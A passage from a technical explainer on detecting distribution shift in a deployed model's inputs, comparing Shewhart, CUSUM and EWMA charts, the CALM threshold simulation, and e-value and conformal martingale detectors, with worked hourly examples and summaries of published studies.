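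*Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources* (Reynolds and Stoumbos, 2004) compares Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts at a fixed number of observations per hour, so smaller samples were taken more often. For each kind, the study paired a chart for the mean with one for the standard deviation and tested the pair on lasting, temporary and gradual changes. Shewhart charts worked best with samples of more than one observation, while CUSUM and EWMA charts worked best with single observations. The best Shewhart pair was worse than the CUSUM and EWMA pairs on almost every measure except simplicity.

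The delay formula helps explain this result. A Shewhart chart needs a group of observations because each test uses only the current sample. A chart that also uses earlier samples can build up the same evidence one observation at a time, without waiting for a group to fill.

Other researchers favour small groups even for CUSUM charts. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *What are the best sample sizes for the Xbar and CUSUM charts?*, recommend two or three observations for a CUSUM for general use. According to Ajadi and Zwetsloot, the corresponding advice for Shewhart charts is three or four. Wu and colleagues also consider the fixed cost of collecting each sample, which can make it cheaper to measure several items together. This reason for grouping is weaker for a deployed model, because its inputs arrive anyway, although each test still takes some computation.

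Operators should not copy the group sizes recommended for factories, which are small because they are meant to detect large shifts. A Shewhart chart needs much larger groups to detect small shifts. In the example stream, the best batch size rises from about 25 requests, which arrive in 90 seconds, for a shift of one standard deviation to 4,600 requests for a shift of 0.05 standard deviations.

Ajadi and Zwetsloot simulated variability charts using single observations and groups, all tuned to one false alarm per 370 observations, with 50,000 runs for each chart. They tried groups of three, five and ten when each observation had two measurements, and groups of 11, 15 and 20 when it had ten. For one chart with separate groups of n observations, they set the level at 0.0027n. Since 0.0027 is 1/370, this is the rule b/T₀ with time counted in observations. The level is 0.027 for groups of ten and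 0.054 for groups of 20.

The table gives some of their results for two uncorrelated measurements, as the average number of observations before an alarm. The EWMA uses single observations and gives the newest one a weight of 0.2. The two grouped charts use the same statistic on groups of ten.

| Change in variance | EWMA | Overlapping groups | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 40% | over 10,000 | 56 | 65 |
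| Rises by 20% | 95 | 156 | 157 |
| Doubles | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Quadruples | 4 | 6 | 14 |

The EWMA detected every increase fastest, but it almost never detected the fall because its lower limit was below zero and the quantity it tracks, a sum of variances, can't be negative. Ajadi and Zwetsloot expect a different lower limit to help. With ten measurements, the lower limit was above zero, and the EWMA detected a 40% fall after 18 observations, compared with ten for overlapping groups of 11.

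The best group size again depended on the size of the change. With two measurements and separate groups, groups of five and ten detected small and moderate increases in variance about equally fast, while groups of three and five were faster for large ones. Ajadi and Zwetsloot recommend single observations where possible, and overlapping groups for users who want to group their data. They compared only three group sizes for each number of measurements and did not search for the best size.

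Their figures for separate groups may overstate the delay after a large change. To allow for changes that begin inside a group, their conversion adds n/2 to the delay for a change that begins with a new group. This is equivalent to setting q to zero in the delay formula, as if the group in which the change begins could never raise an alarm. With daily batches in the example, the conversion would give a delay of 36 hours for a shift of 0.2, but the correct delay is 14 hours.

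In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) monitor a model's errors by accumulating evidence through bets against the hypothesis that its error rate is acceptable. They report that averaging batches of ten tends to shorten the detection delay. However, their batches supply ten observations at each time step instead of one, so the monitor receives ten times as much data, and the result doesn't show that grouping a fixed stream would help. They also found that a sliding window can shorten the delay, but that a monitor relying on fewer recent observations is more likely to raise a false alarm when those observations are misleading.

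## Accumulating evidence from one batch to the next

A monitor that tests each batch alone makes no use of evidence that falls short of the threshold. Suppose the operators in the example watch for a rise in the scores and test every hour at a level of 1/2,400, so an hourly mean has to exceed 0.106 to raise an alarm. Four consecutive means of 0.06, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.08 would raise no alarm. The mean over all four hours is 0.065, which is 4.1 standard errors above 0. Without a shift, a mean that high would occur in only about one four-hour period in 50,000.

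A four-hour batch would have caught this rise if it had covered the right four hours. The CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) don't depend on such luck, because they carry evidence forward from each batch to the next.

### Two running summaries

Let zᵢ be the mean of hour i divided by its standard error, which is 0.0316 for 1,000 requests. The CUSUM for a rise starts at zero and follows the rule

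Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k).

The operators raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains why the rule needs both k and the reset to zero. A plain running total wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has shifted. Subtracting k from each value pulls the total down unless the scores have risen. The reset discards old evidence of normal conditions, which a new shift would otherwise have to cancel out first.

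The best k is half the shift that the operators most want to detect, measured in standard errors. A shift of 0.05 is 1.58 standard errors of an hourly mean, so k = 0.79. A higher h gives fewer false alarms and slower detection. For one false alarm per 2,400 hours, h is about 3.90.

The EWMA follows the rule

Eᵢ = λzᵢ + (1 − λ)Eᵢ₋₁.

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest batch. With λ = 0.2, the newest batch counts for 20%, the one before it for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on. With λ = 1, the EWMA uses only the newest batch. The operators raise an alarm for a rise when E exceeds L × √(λ/(2 − λ)). The square root is the long-run standard deviation of E, and L sets the false-alarm rate.

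*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) tabulates suitable values of λ and L. For a mean time to false alarm of 2,000 batches, the best λ is 0.10 to 0.12 for a shift of one standard error and 0.28 to 0.32 for a shift of two. A λ of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for the example. Interpolating in the tables gives an L of about 3.25 when only rises can trigger an alarm, so the threshold for E is 1.08.

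The table follows both summaries through six hours.

| Hour | Mean score | z | z − k | CUSUM (alarm above 3.90) | EWMA (alarm above 1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.26 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.63 | −1.42 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.90 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 2.53 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 3.32 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 1.74 | 5.06 | 1.27 |

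In hour 2, 0.47 − 1.42 is negative, so the CUSUM returns to zero. It then rises for four hours, and both the CUSUM and the EWMA cross their thresholds in hour 6. The hour after the CUSUM's last zero, here hour 3, is an estimate of when the shift began.

Machine-learning software often calls the same method the Page–Hinkley test. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, point out that the two are mathematically equivalent. The Page–Hinkley version keeps the plain total of z − k and measures how far it has risen above its lowest point. In the table, that total falls to −0.95 in hour 2 and reaches 4.11 in hour 6, a rise of 5.06. In practice, users of the Page–Hinkley test usually compare each value with the average of all the data so far, including the current value, while quality engineers use a fixed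 baseline. A fixed baseline suits input monitoring better, because that average gradually moves toward the shifted values.

### Delays in the example

Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of batches until a CUSUM raises an alarm. If the true shift is δ standard errors, let c = k − δ and x = 2c(h + 1.166). Then

average number of batches ≈ (eˣ − x − 1)/(2c²).

The 1.166 is a correction for the fact that the CUSUM moves in jumps. The calculation for the example, with a CUSUM for a rise of 0.05, goes as follows:

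1. With no shift, c = k = 0.79 and 2c² = 1.25. For a mean time to false alarm of 2,400 hours, eˣ − x − 1 must equal 3,000, so x = 8.01 and h = 3.90.
2. For a shift of 0.05, c = −0.79 and x = −8.01. The average delay is 7.01/1.25, or 5.6 hours.
3. For a shift of 0.02, or 0.63 standard errors, c = 0.16 and x = 1.60. The average delay is 47 hours.
4. For a shift of 0.2, the formula gives 0.9 hours, which is impossible because the first test comes after a full hour. A direct calculation gives a 95% chance of an alarm at the first test and an average of 1.05 hours.

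If the true shift is exactly k, c is zero and the formula above doesn't work. *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) gives (h + 1.166)² for this case. In the example, the delay is about 26 hours for a shift of 0.025.

The next table compares the average delays, in hours, with those of tests on single batches. All the monitors watch for a rise and have the same 2,400-hour target. The last column uses whichever batch length detects each shift fastest.

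| Shift | CUSUM tuned to 0.05 | CUSUM tuned to 0.02 | Hourly batches tested alone | Best batch length, tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 47 | 26 | 296 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 26 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |

The CUSUM figures are calculated for a shift that begins at the start of a batch. If the shift begins partway through a batch, detection takes at most half an hour longer.

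Carrying evidence forward cuts the delay in detecting a shift of 0.05 from 26 hours to about six. But a CUSUM tuned to 0.05 takes longer to detect a shift of 0.02 than a daily single-batch test, which takes 34 hours. The smaller shift is below this CUSUM's k, so the CUSUM still tends to drift down after the shift begins, and an alarm requires a run of hours with unusually high values. Tuning to 0.02, with k = 0.32 and h = 8.62, removes this weakness and adds only an hour or two to the delays for the larger shifts.

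Batch length matters much less for a CUSUM than for single-batch tests. If the operators updated it after every request instead of every hour, the approximation would give an average delay of 5,608 requests for a shift of 0.05, again 5.6 hours. This would save at most the half hour that a shift beginning mid-batch can add.

The operators run a second CUSUM on −z to detect falls as well. Two CUSUMs produce twice as many false alarms, so each needs a mean time to false alarm of 4,800 hours. For the version tuned to 0.05, this raises h to 4.34 and the detection delay to 59 hours for a shift of 0.02 and 6.2 hours for a shift of 0.05.

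### What the CUSUM is optimal for

The CUSUM has a mathematical guarantee that the EWMA lacks. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that in 1971 Gary Lorden considered all monitors whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ. He judged each by its average delay when the shift begins at the worst time and the data before it are the least helpful. Lorden proved that the CUSUM comes close to the smallest possible worst-case delay as γ grows. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by this criterion.

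The guarantee requires independent data and full knowledge of the distributions before and after the shift. In the general form of the CUSUM, each new value x adds log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities before and after the shift. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by a known amount, this reduces to z − k, apart from a constant factor. Operators must therefore choose in advance which statistic to follow and the direction and size of the shift to look for. Zwetsloot and colleagues stress that the CUSUM was never meant to detect shifts of every size efficiently, and that its design should start from the smallest shift that matters.

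A test on single batches is a CUSUM with h = 0 and k equal to the test's threshold. Bourazas uses this to show that the usual three-standard-error chart is optimal for a shift of six standard errors. By the same reasoning, the hourly test in the example has a threshold of 3.34 standard errors and is optimal for a shift of twice that, which is 0.21. This is why it matches the CUSUM for a shift of 0.2 but does badly for a shift of 0.02.

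Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running a single-batch test alongside a CUSUM or EWMA. Lucas and Saccucci suggest setting the single-batch limit at 4.0 to 4.5 standard errors, so that the test adds few false alarms. In the example, the operators could combine the CUSUM tuned to 0.02 with an alarm for any hour more than 4.5 standard errors above 0. The extra rule would cause about one false alarm in 294,000 hours and would have a 97% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 in the first full hour.

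The EWMA has no comparable guarantee, but it performs about as well. Lucas and Saccucci compared the two with both set to a mean time to false alarm of 465 observations. The EWMA took 33 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and the CUSUM took 38. For a shift of one standard deviation they took 10.1 and 10.4, and for two they both took about 4. Lucas and Saccucci concluded that the difference has little practical importance. One weakness of the EWMA is that it doesn't reset. If it is near its lower limit when the scores rise, it first has to climb back, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation increases to 13.3 observations.

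Both methods can start partway to the threshold. This is useful when operators launch a model or restart the monitor after a repair, because the inputs are then more likely to be wrong. For a one-standard-deviation shift present from the beginning, starting the CUSUM at h/2 cut the delay from 10.4 observations to 6.4 in Lucas and Saccucci's comparison. The mean time to false alarm fell only from 465 to 430.

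### Errors that accumulate too

A CUSUM accumulates any constant error in the baseline along with evidence of a shift. Suppose the reference sample is 20 times the size of an hourly batch, and its mean is two of its own standard errors too low. Each hourly mean then appears too high by about 0.45 of the hourly mean's standard error. For the CUSUM tuned to 0.05, the mean time to false alarm drops from 2,400 hours to about 120. For hourly batches tested alone, it drops to about 530. A reference sample 20 times the batch size, a reasonable minimum for single-batch tests, is therefore too small for this CUSUM. If the reference sample were four weeks of traffic, or 672,000 requests, a mean two standard errors too low would reduce the CUSUM's mean time to false alarm to about 1,350 hours.

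*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes a CUSUM for models in mobile networks. The CUSUM includes an allowance of two standard errors for error in the estimated baseline, but in one run the actual error was larger.

Positive correlation between batches can make false alarms more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 takes an average of 200 observations to raise a false alarm when the data are independent, but only 38 when each value carries over half of the previous value's deviation from the mean. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the ones before it and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

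The threshold h also can't be interpreted without k. With h = 4, a one-sided CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 340 batches if k = 0.5, but about every 27 if k = 0. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a CUSUM on models that predict disease risk. Raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight reduced the number of false alarms in 48 runs from 59 to 11. However, the monitor then detected 38 of the 48 shifts instead of 41, and its average delay on those it detected rose from 1.5 to 2.9 windows. Even at the higher threshold, there was a false alarm every 52 windows on average.

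### Trials on medical images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) at the US Food and Drug Administration tested the CUSUM on the inputs of medical AI. They simulated a clinic that receives 100 CT images a day, measured how closely each image resembled the training data, and averaged the results by day. In the first month, up to 1% of each day's images showed the body from the wrong angle, and in the second month 3% to 5% did. The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. A chart that tested each day alone with three-standard-deviation limits first raised an alarm on day 34, and most later days stayed within its limits.

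The comparison somewhat favours the CUSUM. The paper describes half a standard deviation as a common choice for k and four standard deviations as a common choice for h. With those settings and independent, normally distributed daily averages, a two-sided CUSUM raises its first false alarm after about 170 days on average, compared with 370 for the three-standard-deviation chart. The result also comes from a single simulated stream. In another test, which added children's chest X-rays to a stream of adults', the CUSUM detected the change quickly but had raised false alarms before it.

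In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM Chart*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) used a CUSUM to monitor how often a breast-cancer detection model gave a negative result. The CUSUM detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 4.3 to 4.9 days for a CUSUM tuned to that change, depending on whether it detects changes in one direction or both. The free tool *AIM-CU* calculates a CUSUM's constants and estimated delays for clinical AI from the user's acceptable false-alarm rate.

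### Sliding windows and the CALM algorithm

A CUSUM on the mean will miss changes that leave the mean unchanged. To detect other changes, such as a new pattern in embeddings, operators can use a distance such as MMD to compare the latest W inputs with the reference sample after each new input. But successive windows overlap, so the false-alarm rate for a fixed threshold is unknown.

The simulation that Cobb and colleagues use to set a separate threshold for each early test is called CALM. For a reference sample of N inputs and a mean time to false alarm of 1/α tests, it works as follows:

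1. Draw 2W − 1 inputs at random from the reference sample and arrange them as a short stream. The other N − 2W + 1 inputs serve as the reference for this run.
2. Slide a window of W inputs along the stream. It has W possible positions. At each one, compute the distance between the window and the reduced reference.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, for example 25,000.
4. Set the first threshold so that a fraction α of the runs exceed it at the first position, and discard those runs.
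5. Set the second threshold so that a fraction α of the remaining runs exceed it at the second position, and discard those. Continue up to position W.
6. In use, apply the W thresholds in order, then keep the last one for all later tests.

Steps 4 and 5 discard runs so that each threshold is conditional on no earlier alarm. By the last position, the window's inputs have been through as many earlier tests as the inputs in any later window will have been, so the threshold no longer needs to change. Step 1 keeps the stream separate from the reference because a window would look too similar to a reference containing the same inputs, making the thresholds too low.

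Recomputing MMD from scratch would take on the order of N² operations per run, where N is the number of reference inputs. Cobb and colleagues reuse earlier sums, which reduces the total for all runs to the order of N² plus N times the number of runs. For 20,000 reference inputs and 100,000 runs, that is roughly 17,000 times fewer operations.

CALM was tested on four artificial changes, including a shift in the mean of 20 variables and a square of data points that lost its centre. The reference sample had 1,000 inputs, the window had 25, and the target mean times to a false alarm ranged from 128 to 1,024 tests. With CALM, the actual mean time was within about 1% of the target on average. Two earlier methods, the B-statistic and LSDD-Inc, typically missed it by 15% to 25%. On one dataset, the B-statistic's mean time went from about 30% too long at the shortest target to about 30% too short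 at the longest.

The published version of LSDD-Inc would have done much worse. Its mean times were so far above the target that Cobb and colleagues had to shrink its reference sample to finish the experiment. Better calibration didn't slow detection. When they set CALM with MMD to the same false-alarm rate as the B-statistic, which also uses MMD, the two detected changes equally quickly.

A larger experiment used tissue scans for cancer diagnosis. Scans from three hospitals represented normal conditions, and the shift was a switch to scans from a fourth. An autoencoder reduced each scan to 32 numbers. With 20,000 reference scans and a window of 100, the mean time to a false alarm was 4,949 tests, close to the target of 5,000. After the switch, the average detection delay was 52.8 scans. The switch was abrupt and complete, and detection would take longer if only a few of the incoming scans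 came from the new hospital.

Newer detectors still rely on simulation for their thresholds. In *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025), a faster MMD method had shorter detection delays than three earlier ones, including the B-statistic, at equal mean times to false alarm. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) derives a theoretical threshold for another such method, but uses it only as a guide and sets the final value by simulation. Monitors built from e-values can avoid this simulation.

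Franck and colleagues apply the same idea as CALM to a CUSUM that checks whether a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes. After each batch, they simulate 5,000 possible values of the CUSUM, starting from simulated values that have not yet crossed the threshold. They then set the new threshold so that a fraction α of the 5,000 values exceed it. Unlike a fixed threshold, this handles batches of varying size. When the target mean time to false alarm was 200 batches, the mean they obtained was between 205 and 234.

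CALM assumes that inputs are independent and that the reference sample is much larger than the window. If requests from the same user arrive in bursts, drawing single requests at random makes the thresholds too low, as it does in a permutation test. The 1% error is an average over 100 reference samples in the artificial tests and 150 set-ups in the hospital test, so it does not show how far off the false-alarm rate can be for an operator with only one reference sample.

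The number of simulated runs limits how low a false alarm rate the operators can aim for. Testing after every request in the example would require an α of 1 in 2.4 million, and almost certainly none of 100,000 runs would be that extreme. A practical alternative is to move a 24-hour window forward one hour at a time and treat each hour as a single input. The operators would then need 24 thresholds at α = 1/2,400, and about 42 of the 100,000 runs would exceed the first threshold. Drawing whole hours from the reference sample would also keep together each user's requests from the same hour.

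## Tests that stay valid however often they are checked

Every threshold so far depends on a testing schedule. Bonferroni requires the number of tests, and CALM requires a simulation of the monitor exactly as it will run. If the operators later check more often, they have to recalculate the threshold. They can instead treat monitoring as a series of bets against the no-shift hypothesis. The winnings measure the evidence for a shift, and one threshold covers every check.

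### A running bet

The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. Each batch multiplies it by an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no shift. The bettor can therefore expect to get richer only if the inputs have shifted. The bettor's wealth is the running product of the e-values, which is called a test martingale. The operators raise an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is now the largest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

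In the example, a suitable e-value for detecting a rise of 0.05 is the probability density of the hourly mean m if the scores have risen by that amount, divided by its density if they haven't risen. For 1,000 requests, this ratio is exp(50m − 1.25). The table applies it to the six hourly means from the CUSUM example, with α = 5%, so the alarm is at 20.

| Hour | Mean score | e-value | Wealth (alarm at 20) |
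|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 5.75 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 9.49 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3.49 | 42.5 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 15.6 | 665 |

The alarm comes in hour 5. The logarithm of each e-value is 1.58 × (z − k), where z and k are the same as in the CUSUM. The logarithm of wealth is therefore the CUSUM's running total multiplied by 1.58, without the reset to zero.

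Ville's inequality guarantees that, with no shift, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, imagine many bettors who each start with 1 and stop if they reach 20. No bet is favourable, so their average wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those bettors alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. The inequality limits the chance of reaching the threshold at any time, so extra checks need no correction.

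The guarantee is usually conservative because wealth tends to jump past 20 instead of landing on it. In this example, the true chance of ever raising a false alarm is about 2%.

Batches can also vary in size without changing the threshold. The e-value for n requests is exp(n × (0.05m − 0.00125)), so for the same m, a night batch of 100 changes wealth less than an afternoon batch of 1,900. To detect falls as well, the operators bet half of the initial unit on a rise and half on a fall. The half on a rise must then grow 40-fold to reach 20 by itself, which takes about half an hour longer if the scores rise by 0.05.

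### Betting on ranks

The e-value above requires the operators to know the distribution of the batch mean. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, require only that the inputs are exchangeable when there is no shift. They give each input a score, rank it among all the scores so far and convert the rank to a p-value. If high scores are the suspicious ones, the p-value of the nth input is

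p = (number of larger scores + λ × number of equal scores)/n.

The new score counts as equal to itself, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the earlier scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the new one is 0.8, one score is larger, so p falls between 0.2 and 0.4.

With exchangeable inputs, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain, the p-values are then independent and uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely whatever came before. The bettor chooses a non-negative function f that averages 1 over that range, and wealth after n inputs is

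f(p₁) × f(p₂) × … × f(pₙ).

One classic choice is f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5 this is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.9 nearly halves it. Wealth grows when small p-values are more common than expected.

The choice of f determines which shifts the bettor can detect, but it doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, from the guide to the Python library MAPIE, describes two choices. The "jumper" bets on an excess of small p-values and reacts mainly to shifts that produce them. The "plug-in" estimates the distribution of the p-values as they arrive, so it can detect more kinds of shift, but it needs a warm-up period.

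### Two problems with a long-running bet

A bettor loses money before the inputs shift. In the example, the logarithm of wealth falls by 1.25 per normal hour on average and rises by 1.25 per hour after a shift of 0.05. If the shift comes after 100 days, the bettor needs another 100 days to get back to 1 unit, even though the bet matches the shift exactly. A bettor who adjusts the stakes to past results loses less but still has losses to recover.

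The second problem arises only when each input is ranked against all earlier ones. After a shift, the shifted inputs join the pool and make later ones look ordinary. If a model receives normal inputs for a day and shifted ones for the next, half of the pool is shifted by the end of the second day. In time, shifted inputs make up most of the pool and the p-values return to nearly uniform. A shift soon after launch can therefore pass without an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 conformal martingales on a simulated shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Even when some normal data preceded the shift, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it.

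### Restarting the bet at every possible change time

A bet that began just before the shift would have no old losses. The operators don't know when that is, so they start a new bet every hour and keep all of them running. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed this idea into a general method. In one version, the operators add up the wealth of all the bets, and the total D follows the rule

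Dₜ = (Dₜ₋₁ + 1) × eₜ,

where eₜ is the e-value for hour t and the 1 is the new stake. For the six hours in the table, D is 2.1, 0.3, 7.6, 82, 290 and 4,549.

With no shift, the expected total is never more than the expected amount staked, which is 1 unit per hour. If the operators raise an alarm only when the total reaches 2,400, they must on average have staked at least 2,400 units by then. The mean time to false alarm is therefore at least 2,400 hours, which meets their target without any simulation. D passes this threshold in hour 6. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that, with such a detector, the chance of a false alarm within the first m hours is also at most m/2,400, or 10% in the first ten days.

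A second version tracks only the most successful bet. It is a CUSUM with a threshold of 4.92, compared with 3.90 for the CUSUM tuned to the same target using Siegmund's approximation. The higher threshold raises the average delay in detecting a shift of 0.05 from 5.6 to 6.9 hours, and the actual mean time to false alarm to about 12,000 hours. Tracking the total of all the bets is less conservative, with a mean time to false alarm of about 6,000 hours. The total is always at least as large as the most successful bet, so at the same threshold it raises an alarm no later.

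The threshold of an e-detector depends on how many bets the operators start. If they started one with every request, they would need a threshold of 2.4 million, and the version that follows the best bet would take about 11 hours to detect a shift of 0.05. They can avoid such a high threshold and long delay by starting only one bet an hour, and they can still check all the running bets as often as they like.

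The operators also don't have to choose a single size of shift to test for. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey, explains that a weighted average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so they could give half the weight to bets on a shift of 0.02 and half to bets on 0.05.

Operators who want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can also use restarting. They divide a single unit among all future starting times, so the total remains a fair bet and the threshold stays at 1/α. Later bets get smaller stakes, so they have to grow more to reach it. Liu and colleagues use stakes that shrink slightly faster than 1/t. With those stakes and α = 5%, a bet that starts after 100 quiet days in the example has to multiply its money by about 4 million. That takes about 13 hours against a shift of 0.05 and about five hours against a shift of 0.1. After 100 days, separate hourly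 tests on a shrinking false-alarm budget have almost no power.

### How long the delays can be

In September 2026, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that standard conformal martingales can be very slow to detect a shift. In one of their examples, the betting function matches the shift exactly, yet when the shift follows a long stable period, the delay is almost certainly at least about 9% of that period. After 100 stable days, the delay would be at least about nine days.

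Vovk had also built CUSUM-type versions that control the mean time to false alarm. They compare current wealth with earlier wealth, so old losses should not matter. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the detection delay of these versions can still grow with the square root of the mean time to false alarm. In their first example, the bet pays out on high p-values but the shift moves p-values towards the middle, so the bet loses money even after the shift, which makes this a harsh test. Their second example is more convincing. It splits the money between two bets, one of which is exactly right for the coming shift. That bet loses money faster before the shift, so almost all the remaining money is on the wrong bet when the shift comes.

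Their own method starts every bet afresh, with the money divided among the betting functions in the original proportions. It also learns from recent p-values which ranks have become more common. For late shifts, the delay is approximately

- log T/D when the operators limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, where T is the number of inputs before the shift
- log γ/D when they want a mean time to false alarm of γ inputs.

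D is the average log-likelihood ratio per shifted input, which measures how different the two distributions are. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, to a first approximation, no detector can be faster under either kind of limit. If the mean time to false alarm is 2.4 million requests, its square root is 1,549 and its logarithm is 14.7, though the actual delays also depend on the constants.

In their simulations, they tested a simpler version with a fixed betting function, 0.15p^(−0.85), and α = 5%. The data were normal with standard deviation 1, and the mean jumped from 0 to 1.2 after T observations. They ran 50 streams for each T and stopped monitoring 5T observations after the shift.

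| Observations before the shift | Detected without restarts | Detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | over 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The restarted method detected the latest plotted shift about 350 times faster than the other method. The true ratio is larger, because the other method had not raised an alarm when monitoring stopped. Restarting also shortened the detection delay, especially for later shifts, in a similar simulation with a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 and a mixture of five betting functions.

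These gains are large in large part because the betting function is aggressive. On average it lowers the logarithm of wealth by 1.05 per normal observation and raises it by at most 0.28 per shifted one. Without restarts, the old method would need at least 3.7 shifted observations to recover from each normal one, and more once shifted data enter the pool, so it had almost no chance of raising an alarm before the cut-off. The low detection rate at T = 250 shows that shifted data in the pool remain a problem even with restarts, since the new bets still rank inputs against that pool. The simulations also don't test the learning step on which the optimality proof depends. For this shift D is 0.72, so the formula gives a delay of about 11 observations after 2,000 normal ones, while the simpler version took 34.5.

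### Ranking against one frozen reference sample

Ranking every new input against the same fixed reference sample keeps shifted data out of the pool, but Ville's inequality then no longer applies. The inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, and here the p-values all share the reference sample's errors, so past p-values help to predict the next one. With 1,000 reference requests, the average p-value typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.009 even when nothing has shifted. A bettor who learned to exploit this bias could turn 1 unit into 20 in about 6,000 requests, or six hours in the example.

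Users can easily overlook this condition. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, present a package whose sample code bets on p-values from a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. They describe this threshold as a 1% limit on false alarms but warn that the limit holds only if the p-values are valid given the past, which these p-values are not.

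Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, add a penalty to make up for the reference sample's errors. Let p̂ be the share of reference scores at or below the new score, η the size and direction of the bet, and ε the largest plausible error in p̂. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, each input multiplies wealth by

1 + κ × (η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η|ε),

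where κ is a constant that keeps the result between 0 and 2. The bettor gains only if p̂ differs from 0.5 by more than ε on average. For a reference sample of n scores, ε can be √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the chance that the reference sample is worse than the penalty allows. The overall chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α + (1 − α)δ, or just under 10% if both are 5%.

This penalty can make small shifts undetectable. With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, ε is 0.043, while a shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves the average of p̂ by only 0.014. The operators in the example would need more than about 9,300 reference requests to detect such a shift at all.

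The penalty also reduces wealth during quiet periods, because it applies to every non-zero bet. Liu and colleagues respond by restarting the bets, with the shrinking stakes described above. In their simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method grew from 24 inputs for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal inputs. In the latter case, the restarted method detected 90% of shifts within 72 inputs, compared with 245 for the original. They also tested photographs, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score and corrupting the images after 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images for the restarted method and 245 for the original. These gains of two to five times are a better guide to the benefit of restarting than the factor of 350, because here both methods adjust their bets as data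 arrive.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by working out the exact odds. A reference sample of n scores leaves n + 1 gaps into which a new score can fall. With no shift, the probability that the tth new score falls into a given gap is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap)/(n + t).

Three reference scores create four gaps, and the first new score has probability 1/4 of landing in each. If it lands in the top gap, the next score has probability 2/5 of landing there and 1/5 of landing in each of the others, because the first result suggests that the top gap is wide. A bet at these odds is exactly fair given the earlier ranks, so Ville's inequality applies again.

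In nine simulated settings with 1,000 reference values, this method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than Shaer and colleagues' method to detect 80% of shifts. The difference was much larger with small reference samples. On corrupted images with only 30 reference images, it reached 80% detection after 23 images, while the other method needed 3,757.

Kuang and Xia's main bet, on whether scores have moved up or down, almost never detected changes that left the distribution symmetric around the same centre, such as a wider spread. Shaer and colleagues' method almost never detected them either. A second bet, on whether scores have moved towards the tails or the middle, detected nearly all of these changes within 1,000 observations. Splitting the money equally between the two bets covers both kinds of change but slightly slows detection.

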